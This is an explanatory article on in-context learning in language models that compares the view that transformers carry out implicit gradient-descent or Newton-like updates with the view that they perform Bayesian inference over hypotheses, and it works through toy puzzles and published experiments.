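# In-context learning in language models: inferring structure or adapting to the prompt's history

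## What it means for a model to learn within a prompt

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. What it writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and its prompt, the text that a user supplies. In-context learning is an improvement in the model's predictions that comes from material in the prompt, while the weights stay the same. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", and then ends on "goodbye". A capable model continues in French. The two pairs are enough to set the task, even though the prompt never mentions translation, and they have no effect once the prompt is gone.

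Researchers broadly agree that language models can learn within a prompt, but they disagree about what sort of change this learning is. The disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of how the network gets from a prompt to a prediction.

### From a prompt to a prediction

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers train it by making it predict each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. The penalty at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The average penalty is called the loss.

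Gradient descent lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights. For each weight, the training program calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this on the next batch of text, many thousands of times. After training ends, the weights stay fixed and the model only makes forward passes, each of which runs the network once from prompt to next-token prediction.

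Most language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Every token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from other positions in the prompt, and then a small network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms each position's vector separately. Both add their results to the vector instead of replacing it, so *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the running sum as a channel through which earlier layers pass information to later ones.

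Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes three vectors, usually called the query, key and value. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes them as a request, an address and some content. The head takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key of each position it may read, divides by the square root of the number of entries in the vector, and turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head outputs the weighted average of the values, which in effect moves information from the tokens it reads to the current one.

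A head can read only its own position and earlier ones. The network enforces this with a mask, which sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity so that their shares are zero. Without the mask, a head could read the token that the network is supposed to predict.

This lets a network with fixed weights adapt to a prompt. The matrices that produce the requests, addresses and contents are weights and do not change after training, but the shares depend on the prompt. In Zhao's account, the weights hold a general procedure, and the activations (the intermediate numbers of a forward pass) hold whatever the network has extracted from the prompt.

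### In-context and in-weights learning

In-context learning became widely known in 2020 through GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot), with one (one-shot), and with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). For one task, they put a random space or punctuation mark between the letters of a word, so that "succession" became "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and asked for the original. GPT-3 solved 8.26% of these zero-shot, 45.4% with one example and 67.2% with a hundred. An in-context learning curve plots accuracy against the number of examples, and on this task the curves were steeper for larger models.

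The gains were uneven. Given a hundred examples of words spelled backwards, GPT-3 still reversed only 0.44% of words correctly. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 76.2% with no examples to 72.5% with one, then rose to 86.4% with several, although the prompt with no examples also had a different format. Brown and colleagues suspected that models need a few examples to recognise a fill-in-the-blank exercise.

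They used "in-context learning" for the inner of two loops. The outer loop is training, which slowly changes the weights over a vast number of documents. The inner loop runs inside the forward pass over a single sequence. The capacity is older than the name. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) traces it to research on "fixed-weight learning" in the early 1990s, and to a 2001 experiment in which Hochreiter and colleagues trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that predates the transformer, to do regression on examples in its input. *Nested Learning* (2025) accordingly defines in-context learning as the ability of a model of any architecture to adapt to a given context. Lampinen and colleagues use the term so broadly that "learning" implies little. For them, any sequence task in which context lowers the loss on later predictions elicits some in-context learning, even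 repeating a pattern that appeared a few steps earlier.

In-weights learning is what training has stored in the parameters. It is easy to confuse with in-context learning, because a correct answer after a few examples may draw on either. A model that translates "goodbye" into French, for example, must have been trained on some French. Brown and colleagues left open the possibility that GPT-3 learns some tasks from scratch at the time of use and only recognises others from training. They thought word-scrambling was a good candidate for a task that might be learned from scratch, while translation clearly had to come from training.

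Two experiments on labels strengthened the doubt, and The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, an overview in an online magazine, compares them. Min and colleagues gave models examples with random labels, and on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks the models improved about as much as with correct ones. The examples apparently helped by showing the format, the kind of input and the permitted answers. Wei and colleagues flipped the labels, so that a favourable review, for example, was labelled "negative". Small models still answered from prior knowledge, but large ones followed the flipped labels. To do that, a model has to take the pairing of inputs and labels from the prompt, so recognition of a familiar task cannot fully explain how large models use the examples. It could still explain much of it, since swapping two labels is not a very unusual pattern.

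Separating what a model learns from the prompt from what its weights already store more cleanly requires tests in which only one of them could supply the answer. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, built two such tests from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Their in-context test shows two characters that never occurred in training, four times each, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random for that sequence. The weights cannot contain the answer, and guessing between the two labels gives 50% accuracy. Their in-weights test uses characters and labels from training but leaves the character being tested out of the earlier examples, so the model cannot get its label from the prompt, and chance accuracy is around 1 in 1,600. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning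 Tasks* (2026) uses the same approach for pairs of adjacent tokens. One test uses only rare tokens, which the model must look up in the prompt, and the other uses common tokens and leaves the target pair out of the prompt.

In-context and in-weight learning can both contribute to a single answer. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) writes the prediction as αg + (1 − α)h, where g depends only on the question, h combines only labels from the prompt, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that can differ for every input. Real transformers don't separate the two this neatly, but the formula is a useful reminder that an answer often depends only partly on what the model learned from the prompt.

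### The form of the update and its object

The question of what kind of change takes place in the prompt combines two separate questions: how predictions change, and what the update is about. Predictions may shift a little with each example, as under gradient descent, or they may stay undecided between several possibilities until an example settles which is right. The update may concern the structure that generated the sequence, such as a hidden rule, graph or causal system, or it may concern the surface of the prompt, meaning which tokens and labels have occurred, how often, and next to what.

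It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour which form its learning takes. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on linear and quadratic functions, then gave them prompts that switched from linear examples to quadratic ones. The more linear examples came before the switch, the worse the quadratic predictions were after it. Further quadratic examples reduced the error, but with diminishing returns. This result could come from a predictor biased by earlier examples or from a learner that weighs hypotheses. The second would also carry old evidence forward, especially here, since no training sequence switched midway.

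On the object, much confusion comes from the word "causal", which has three quite separate uses in this literature:

- A causal language model is one that works from left to right, with a mask over later tokens. Every GPT-style model is causal in this sense, and it implies nothing about cause and effect.
- In theoretical work on sequences, "causal structure" can mean a pattern of dependencies: which earlier elements a later one depends on. Research by Nichani and colleagues on two-layer transformers uses the phrase in this way.
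- In the sciences generally, a causal claim is about interventions, where someone sets a variable from outside instead of observing its value. Lampinen and colleagues mention agents that learn to run experiments in order to work out a hidden causal system.

A language model might recover every dependency in a sequence and still give wrong answers about interventions. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm, so a model of dependencies would rightly connect the two, but pushing the barometer's needle down does not cause a storm.

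### A puzzle with three bits

A toy case illustrates the two questions. Each input is a row of three bits, and the label equals the bit in one position, which stays the same throughout the prompt. The prompt gives two examples: (1,1,0) has label 1, and (1,0,0) has label 1. The model must then predict the label of (0,1,0).

An eliminator keeps a list of the three possible rules and crosses out any that an example contradicts. The first example rules out the third bit, which was 0 when the label was 1. The second example rules out the second bit for the same reason. Only the first bit remains, and it is 0 in the query, so the eliminator answers 0.

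A linear learner keeps a weight for each bit, all starting at zero, and predicts the sum of the weights of the bits that are on. After each example it adds half of its error to each of those weights, which is one step of gradient descent on the squared error. On (1,1,0) it predicts 0 and is off by 1, so the weights become (0.5, 0.5, 0). On (1,0,0) it predicts 0.5 and is off by 0.5, so the first weight rises by 0.25 to give (0.75, 0.5, 0). On (0,1,0) it then predicts 0.5, because the second weight hasn't changed since the first example, even though the second example rules out the second bit.

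A copier looks for an earlier occurrence of (0,1,0), finds none, and falls back on the most common label so far, which is 1. Chan, Chen and colleagues model a softer copier that averages the prompt's labels, weighting each by how closely its input resembles the query. It would do no better here, because both labels are 1 and any weighted average of them is also 1, apart from a small smoothing term.

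So the same prompt yields 0, 0.5 and 1. The size of these differences depends heavily on the query. For the query (1,0,1), the answers would have been 1, 0.75 and 1, and an experimenter who rounded to the nearest label would have seen no difference. The amount of computation matters too. If the linear learner goes over the two examples a second time, its answer to (0,1,0) drops to 0.375. After a third pass it is about 0.28, and with more passes it approaches 0. The linear learner was learning the right function from the start, but it gets there by a different method from the eliminator.

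The puzzle covers all four combinations of form and object if we add one more learner, a tally that ignores the inputs. The tally starts with one imaginary example of each label and predicts the share of 1s, so its estimate rises from 1/2 to 2/3 after one 1 and to 3/4 after two 1s.

| | Object: generating structure | Object: surface of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual form** | Linear learner: weights drift towards the true rule | Tally: the estimate follows the frequency of labels |
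| **Decisive form** | Eliminator: one example can remove the last rival | Exact copier: one matching input fixes the answer |

The copier belongs in the bottom row because a single match can overturn its answer. If (0,1,0) is added to the prompt with label 0, the copier's answer changes from 1 to 0 at once, even though it hasn't found any rule. How suddenly a model improves therefore doesn't prove whether it has grasped the structure. The learners' places in the table also depend on the problem. If labels were sometimes wrong, no single example could rule out a rule with certainty, and the eliminator would have to adjust its confidence gradually.

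### Three views, perhaps of one system

Three accounts of in-context learning dominate the literature. In the first, the forward pass fits an implicit predictor to the examples and applies it to the query. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) summarises recent theory this way. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes the second, in which the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share by weighing hypotheses by their posterior (their probability given the prompt). In the third, the model copies from earlier in the prompt using induction circuits, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

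These accounts may be compatible. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis: the problem a system solves and its ideal solution (computational), the procedure that approximates that solution (algorithmic), and the physical parts that carry out the procedure (implementation). *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies this scheme to AI. It gives Bayesian models as an example of computational analysis in cognitive science, and induction heads as an example of something to study at the implementation level. Attention heads that match and copy could carry out a procedure whose results approximate ideal inference. But inferring the procedure from its results is risky. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that when human reasoning fits Bayes' rule, people are tempted to assume that something in the mind is applying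 the rule.

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that a forward pass with context gives the same result as a pass without it in which the weights of the MLP have undergone a small, structured change. The context acts as an implicit update, meaning that the model behaves as if its weights had changed, although they stay the same. This equivalence is exact, but it doesn't single out one view of in-context learning, because the update could encode a rule, a weighing of rules or a copied label.

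The views do conflict when they predict different outputs for the same prompt. A model that answers 0.5 to the three-bit query is not eliminating among those three rules, at any level of description. A Bayesian could reply that the model is using a different set of hypotheses, perhaps all weighted sums of the bits, and that 0.5 is a sensible compromise among them. That reply is convincing only if the Bayesian specifies the hypotheses before seeing the answer.

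## The view that the model adjusts an implicit predictor step by step

According to one account of in-context learning, a transformer works much like the linear learner in the three-bit puzzle. During a forward pass, it adjusts a small implicit predictor, such as a straight-line rule, which exists only in its activations.

There is strong evidence for this account in small transformers trained on regression, where the task is to predict a number from other numbers. The evidence is much weaker for language models, and most of the dispute is about whether the regression results apply to them.

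### One attention layer as one gradient step

The account rests on a derivation in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) for a simplified form of attention called linear attention. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights that sum to one. Instead, each head multiplies each value by the dot product of its key with the query and adds up the results.

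Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), and the implicit predictor is y = wx. Its squared-error loss is

L(w) = ½ Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

and one step of gradient descent with step size η changes w by

Δw = η Σ (yᵢ − wxᵢ) xᵢ.

From w = 0, one step gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is therefore

η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x).

A linear attention head outputs the same sum if its keys are the inputs xᵢ, its values are the labels yᵢ, its query is x, and it scales the result by η. The only difference is that gradient descent adds up the yᵢxᵢ before multiplying by x, while attention multiplies each xᵢ by x first.

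With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.1 and the query 3, one step of gradient descent gives w = 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1.0 and predicts 3. Attention computes the scores 1×3 = 3 and 2×3 = 6, and outputs the same prediction, 0.1 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 3. The true rule is y = 2x, so the prediction after one step is half the correct answer of 6.

A second step depends on the errors that remain after the first, but the transformer doesn't store w. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, the layer updates the labels instead. Each token has a slot for its label, and the layer subtracts from it the amount the step added to the prediction for that token's input. The examples' slots then hold the remaining errors, and a step from w = 0 on those errors has the same effect as a second step on the original labels. The query's slot starts at 0 and accumulates the negative of the prediction,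 and the output layer reverses the sign.

| | Slot of (1, 2) | Slot of (2, 4) | Slot of the query | Implied w | Prediction at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 1.0 | 3 |
| After layer 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| After layer 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −5.25 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

Each layer halves the remaining error here, because 1 − 0.1 × (1² + 2²) = 0.5. The derivation depends on dropping the softmax. A softmax head outputs a weighted average of its values, so with labels 2 and 4 its output can't exceed 4 unless something later rescales it.

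### Steps across layers and steps across examples

In the table, every layer uses all the examples at once. A learner could instead use online gradient descent, which updates the weight after each example. The example (1, 2) moves w from 0 to 0.2. The prediction for (2, 4) is then 0.4, which is 3.6 too low, so w rises by 0.1 × 3.6 × 2 = 0.72. After one pass w is 0.92, compared with 1.0 for a single step on both examples together. Some newer architectures build a version of this method, the delta rule, into their layers.

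If the model's steps run across layers, its predictions for a fixed prompt should improve with depth. If they run across examples, the order of the examples can matter. Suppose the second example is (2, 2), so that no single w fits both. A full-batch step, which uses both examples together, gives w = 0.6 in either order. An online pass gives 0.52 if (1, 2) comes first and 0.56 if it comes last.

Both kinds appear in the theoretical work. Von Oswald and colleagues step across layers. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, built a transformer that uses a fixed number of layers to take one gradient step on one example. Forty examples would need about forty times as many layers, so it's hard to see how a model of ordinary depth could process a long prompt this way.

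### What small trained transformers compute

To test whether training would find such weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of regression problems, each with a new random rule and most with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs. They compared it with their hand-built layer on 10,000 further problems. The two layers made nearly identical predictions and responded to small changes in the query in nearly the same way. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights were so close to the hand-built ones that a layer with weights halfway between the two had the same loss. When the inputs were larger than in training, both layers got worse by the same amount.

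After one gradient step from zero, a linear predictor's output is a weighted sum of the labels, as is the output of linear attention. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves the result in its title for a single layer of linear attention. *Context Collapse* (2026), an overview, describes a related proof by Ahn and colleagues, in which the best layer takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which also rescales the different directions of the input. These results are unusually direct evidence about a mechanism, but a single linear layer can't do much else.

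Deeper models are more informative. Transformers with two and five linear attention layers generally did better than the same number of gradient steps, so they were not running plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them almost perfectly with a variant they named GD++. Before each step, GD++ shrinks the inputs along the directions in which the examples vary most, so that one step size suits all directions better. They had to tune additional parameters to get this match, ten of them for the five-layer model, which makes it weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. The match was looser with softmax attention and the normalisation layers of a standard transformer.

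They also relaxed two assumptions that make their regression problems unlike ordinary prompts. The first was that the rule is linear. If an MLP transforms the inputs before the attention layer, gradient descent on a linear rule over the transformed inputs can fit curves, and a small transformer learned sine waves in roughly this way. The second was that each input and its answer share one token. When they are separate, copying can prepare them for learning, on this account. A two-layer model given separate tokens learned to copy each answer next to its input, and then matched one gradient step rather than two.

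Akyürek and colleagues compared a trained transformer with several textbook methods, including gradient descent. Their main model had 16 layers with softmax attention and MLPs, and each training prompt contained 40 examples of a linear rule with eight inputs. Its predictions nearly matched those of ordinary least squares, which calculates the best-fitting weights exactly. In the worked example, least squares divides Σxᵢyᵢ = 10 by Σxᵢ² = 5 and gets w = 2 immediately. A single gradient step and an online pass both matched the transformer's predictions clearly less well. With fewer than eight examples, many rules fit perfectly, and the model's predictions followed the one with the smallest weights, which is also the one least squares gives.

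The result depended on the model's depth. One-layer models came closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the match was not close. Models with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights, and models with eight or more resembled ordinary least squares. The best evidence for gradient descent therefore comes from the shallowest models, which least resemble language models.

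Akyürek and colleagues then looked for the steps of the calculation inside the network. They used probes, small networks trained to read a quantity from the model's activations. The counterpart of Σxᵢyᵢ became readable around layer 7 and the counterpart of the final weights around layer 12, the order in which an algorithm would need them. Probes did worse on a control model trained on only one rule. Still, a probe can read a quantity that the model never uses. Showing that the model uses it would require altering the quantity and seeing the predictions change accordingly.

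A further experiment added noise to the labels. The transformer then behaved like ridge regression with a penalty of σ²/τ², the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the rules' weights across problems. For these problems, ridge regression with that penalty gives exactly the Bayesian prediction, so the results also support the view that the model weighs hypotheses.

### Faster than gradient descent

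Gradient descent also reaches the least-squares answer if it runs for long enough, so a deep model's final predictions can't rule it out. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead examined how the predictions change from layer to layer. They trained a 12-layer transformer on linear rules with 20 inputs, then fitted a separate read-out to each layer to see what the model would have predicted had it stopped there.

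The predictions improved from layer to layer, but much faster than with gradient descent. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer made about as much progress as three iterations of Newton's method. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the model grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

Newton's method is second-order, meaning it uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. The version here keeps an estimate M of 1/Σxᵢ², repeatedly replaces M with 2M − M²Σxᵢ², and sets w = MΣxᵢyᵢ. In the worked example, an initial M of 0.1 gives w = 1.0, the same as one gradient step. The next three iterations give w = 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992. Gradient descent needs seven more steps to get from 1.0 to 1.992 because it halves the remaining error at each step. Newton's method squares the fraction of the error that remains, so 1/4 becomes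 1/16 and then 1/256.

Fu and colleagues also tried inputs whose variance was 100 times larger in some directions than in others. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge on these inputs, because a step small enough for the steep directions makes very little progress along the shallow ones. The transformer matched 21 iterations of Newton's method, as it had on the easier inputs.

Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer with k + 8 layers can in principle carry out k Newton iterations, although their proof replaces the softmax and lets tokens attend to later positions. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gave a construction for logistic regression, in which the answer is a category instead of a number.

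This evidence doesn't single out Newton's method. BFGS, another method that uses curvature, tracked the layers similarly, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method. Their disagreement with von Oswald and colleagues may also be partly about terminology. Fu and colleagues mention later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues, who found that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method and match its speed. These transformers seem to refine an estimate layer by layer, faster than plain gradient descent would.

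An LSTM with the same training had much higher error, fitted recent examples better than old ones, and on the whole resembled online gradient descent. Fu and colleagues suggest that its limited memory is responsible. An LSTM can't return to an earlier example, so it has to learn from each one more or less as it arrives, while attention can read the entire prompt at every layer.

### Context as a change of weights

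Those results all come from models trained for regression. Dherin and colleagues proved more generally that context is equivalent to an implicit update to the MLP. This holds for any prompt, and even for a network with random weights.

Let a be the attention output at the query without the context, let a + δ be the output with it, and let W be the first weight matrix of the MLP. The update is

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / |a|²

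which ensures that (W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ). The matrix ΔW has rank one, meaning that it is a single column multiplied by a single row, and it changes what W does along only one direction of its input. With single numbers in place of vectors, if W is 4 and the context raises a from 2 to 3, the update is 2, because 6 × 2 = 4 × 3.

As the context grows one token at a time, so does the update, and Dherin and colleagues write this growth as a series of gradient steps. They acknowledge that any sequence of additions can be rewritten as gradient steps on some suitably chosen loss, so the rewriting means little by itself. It is more interesting when the loss measures performance on the task, and they show that linear attention with suitable weights achieves this for regression. Each example then contributes the gradient of its own squared error, taken at the initial weights. In the worked example, these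 contributions are 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2 and 0.1 × 4 × 2 = 0.8, which add up to 1.0. The examples therefore make one full-batch step together, even though they arrive one after another. An online pass, where the second example starts from the weight left by the first, would have reached only 0.92.

Outside the linear case, the evidence is experimental. Dherin and colleagues compared the implicit updates in a regression transformer with the updates from finetuning, which trains the actual weights further on the same examples. The two kinds of update reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions.

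The implicit update differs from finetuning because it depends on the query as well as the context. A new question about the same examples requires a new update, whereas finetuning produces one set of weights that is used for every question. Dherin and colleagues approximated these updates with a single fixed one, fitted to as many as 100 queries. It worked well on new queries, though the model had only one layer.

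### Do language models finetune themselves?

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) proposed the boldest version of the account, that GPT models implicitly finetune themselves on the examples in a prompt. They also drop the softmax and rewrite attention as (W₀ + ΔW)q, where q is the query, W₀ stands for attention to the rest of the prompt, and ΔW is the sum, over tokens in the examples, of the product of value and key. The algebra is correct, but it works for any values. In the regression construction the values are errors on the task, and nothing in this derivation requires that.

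The claim therefore depends on the experiments. Dai and colleagues gave two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, up to 32 examples from each of six classification datasets. Separately, they finetuned the models on the same examples in the same order, with one step per example, and updated only the matrices that produce keys and values. They then compared the two:

- Of the answers that finetuning corrected, in-context learning also corrected 86% on average in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one.
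- In the smaller model, the changes that the two methods made to attention outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.186, where 1 means the same direction. For random changes the figure was 0.002.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. On SST-2, a sentiment dataset, the smaller model scored 70.5% with no examples, 73.9% after finetuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt. The gap of almost 19 points between finetuning and in-context learning would be odd if they were the same process. In-context learning also correctly answered 91.8% of the examples that finetuning corrected, but this is no more than one would expect from a method that gets 92.7% of all answers right. Random changes are a poor baseline because they usually make a model worse, and any two changes that improve its answers may well resemble each other more than they resemble random ones.

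Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on the smaller model with a better baseline, a model with random weights, which can't learn in context. On attention outputs, the untrained model scored at least as high as the trained one on four of the five datasets (0.09 against 0.05 on SST-2, for example). On attention scores, however, the trained model scored higher on three of the five. They also found a flaw in the original measure, which scales vectors to the same length before subtracting them. This leaves part of the original vector in both differences, so two unrelated random changes can score 0.25 if they are large enough. That is higher than the average similarity that Dai and colleagues reported for either model.

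Deutch and colleagues add a structural objection. In ordinary training, the gradient for one layer depends on the layers above it, but in a forward pass information moves only upwards, so a layer has no access to that gradient. When they tried a version of gradient descent in which every layer makes its own prediction and learns from its own error, average similarity to in-context learning rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for changes in attention scores, which is still low. The objection does not affect the regression work, because there the gradient belongs to a small implicit predictor, and a layer can compute it from what the layers below have provided.

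Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Revisiting the Hypothesis*, ran a broader test on LLaMa-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights. They compared prompting the model with one to eight examples against finetuning it on the same examples, measuring accuracy and the ten most likely next tokens. They finetuned the whole model and, separately, several parts that might contain an implicit predictor. Prompting and finetuning sometimes gave similar accuracy, but the next-token probabilities consistently differed.

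Shen and colleagues also shuffled eight examples into ten different orders. The order affected the output of in-context learning far more than that of finetuning. Full-batch gradient descent ignores order, so it can't be what the model is doing. Deutch and colleagues reply that this is easy to fix by taking the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues had done. A mask over later tokens also makes order matter, even for a learner that steps across layers, because the computation at early examples can't use later ones. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 2), two masked layers of linear attention give w = 0.94 in one order and 0.98 in the other. But Shen and colleagues had tested finetuning methods that take examples one at a time, and in-context learning was still much more sensitive to order. Their result counts heavily against the finetuning procedures they tried, and less against implicit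 predictors in general. They acknowledge that they could not search every part of the model for one.

One objection to this view is that, at LLaMa's size, the key and query matrices in the construction by von Oswald and colleagues would be more than 99.99% zeros, while LLaMa's real matrices are much denser. This doesn't seem decisive, since a model could store the same computation in different coordinates, where few entries would be zero.

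The other objection is that a model with fixed weights would somehow have to adjust the step size to the length of each prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the N examples, so their construction contains the factor η/N.

Shen and colleagues also object that the regression models were trained only on sequences of inputs and answers, while a language model trains on ordinary text and learns to use examples as a by-product. The tasks differ too. A regression prompt contains everything the model needs to work out the rule, but a prompt that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" mostly identifies the task. It isn't clear what error an implicit predictor would be reducing in that case.

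More recent work has not closed this gap. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) tries to make gradient updates to a model behave more like learning from a prompt, which suggests that ordinary finetuning does not already behave that way.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026, *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*) studied prompts that contain a model's earlier outputs and their scores. They proved that attention with particular weights can imitate REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes outputs more likely in proportion to their reward. In tests on several large language models, the outputs shifted towards the high-scoring examples, and attention to an example correlated strongly with its score. Kaneko and Baldwin state that the correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions. A model that imitated the best-scoring examples would also show both effects,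 so these tests don't distinguish a gradient step from selective copying.

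## The view that the model weighs hypotheses

A prompt that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" is strong evidence that more translations will follow, even though it contains far too little French to teach anyone the language. According to the Bayesian account of in-context learning, a model learns to continue many tasks and kinds of text during training. Its weights then contain these as hypotheses, and during the forward pass the model uses the prompt to update how probable each one is.

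This account predicts that behaviour will often follow an S-shaped curve as examples accumulate, and the behaviour of language models often does. In its simplest form, the account also predicts that shuffling the examples won't matter if their order carries no information, but shuffling affects language models even then.

### Why predicting text would teach inference

Ordinary training never requires a language model to identify a task from examples. Xie and colleagues propose that it learns to do so because documents are coherent. A biography tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that recognises a biography early will predict the rest of it better. The researchers use "concept" to mean the hidden property that the parts of a document share. A prompt that gives Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian, and then ends on "Marie Curie was", calls for the same skill.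 A model that has inferred the concept continues with "Polish".

The ideal prediction is a weighted average over all concepts:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt).

If the examples make one concept far more probable than the rest, the average is almost the same as that concept's prediction, so the model has in effect selected that concept.

Prompts don't look much like documents, however. A biography almost never jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", as a prompt might, and such jumps add noise to the inference. Xie and colleagues treated each concept as a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token from each. They proved that the prediction becomes optimal as examples accumulate if each example carries more information about the concept than the jumps obscure. Every token is evidence, including those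 in the inputs, so longer examples help. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly, so it describes what an ideal predictor of such documents would do but not how a transformer might do it.

To see whether real networks behave this way, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial documents from five concepts and trained small models on them. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length. When the training data came from only one concept, extra examples made no difference. In some settings the models did worse with a few examples than with none, which the researchers attribute to the unfamiliar structure of the prompt. GPT-3's accuracy showed a similar dip on LAMBADA. An LSTM did better than any of the transformers, so this kind of inference doesn't depend on attention.

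The models also failed on prompts from five concepts that were absent from training, as one would expect from a learner that can only choose among stored tasks. But the regression transformers in the previous section coped with a new rule in every prompt. A Bayesian can explain this by making the hypotheses broader, for instance all linear rules. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) divides the best predictor's work into identifying the type of task and then inferring the details within that type. For noisy linear rules, the second step is the ridge regression that Akyürek and colleagues observed, so fitting a predictor and weighing hypotheses can give identical answers on those problems. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, also describes work in which transformers imitated a Bayesian predictor on classes of functions that were not in their training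 data.

### How steady evidence produces a sudden switch

Suppose there are only two hypotheses, c and c′. The prior, p(c), is the probability of c before any examples. The likelihood, p(x | c), is the probability that c gives to the examples x. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the ratio of one hypothesis's probability to the other's:

p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)].

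The left side is the posterior odds, which equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. If the examples are independent under each hypothesis and each one multiplies the odds by r, then after N examples

log odds = log prior odds + N log r.

This is a straight line in N. Converting odds o back into a probability gives

p = o / (1 + o) = 1 / (1 + e^(−log o)),

which is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

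For example, let the prior odds be 1 to 999 and let each example double them.

| Examples | Odds | Log odds | Probability of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | −6.91 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 to 999 | −3.44 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 999 | 0.02 | 51% |
| 15 | 32,768 to 999 | 3.49 | 97% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 to 999 | 6.96 | 99.9% |

An experimenter who recorded only the likelier hypothesis would see no change for nine examples and then a switch at the tenth, even though the tenth example carried exactly as much evidence as the first. An abrupt learning curve therefore doesn't prove that the mechanism is discrete. The prior determines when the switch happens. If it were 32 times more favourable, the whole curve would move five examples to the left and keep its shape.

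### Coin flips that turn into a pattern

Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, looked for such switches in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. They showed a model a list of heads and tails and asked whether a random process or a non-random algorithm had produced it. Each list repeated one of nine patterns, and the lists varied in length. When the list was short, the model answered "random" with high confidence. Past a certain length, which differed between patterns, its answer quickly changed to "non-random", also with high confidence.

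In another task, the model had to continue the list. Bigelow and colleagues added up the probability it gave to every six-flip continuation that matched the pattern. With a pattern of three flips, only 3 of the 64 possible continuations match. As the list grew, one version of GPT-3.5 went from producing seemingly random flips to repeating the pattern with near certainty. An older version changed more smoothly on longer patterns and never gave the pattern as high a probability.

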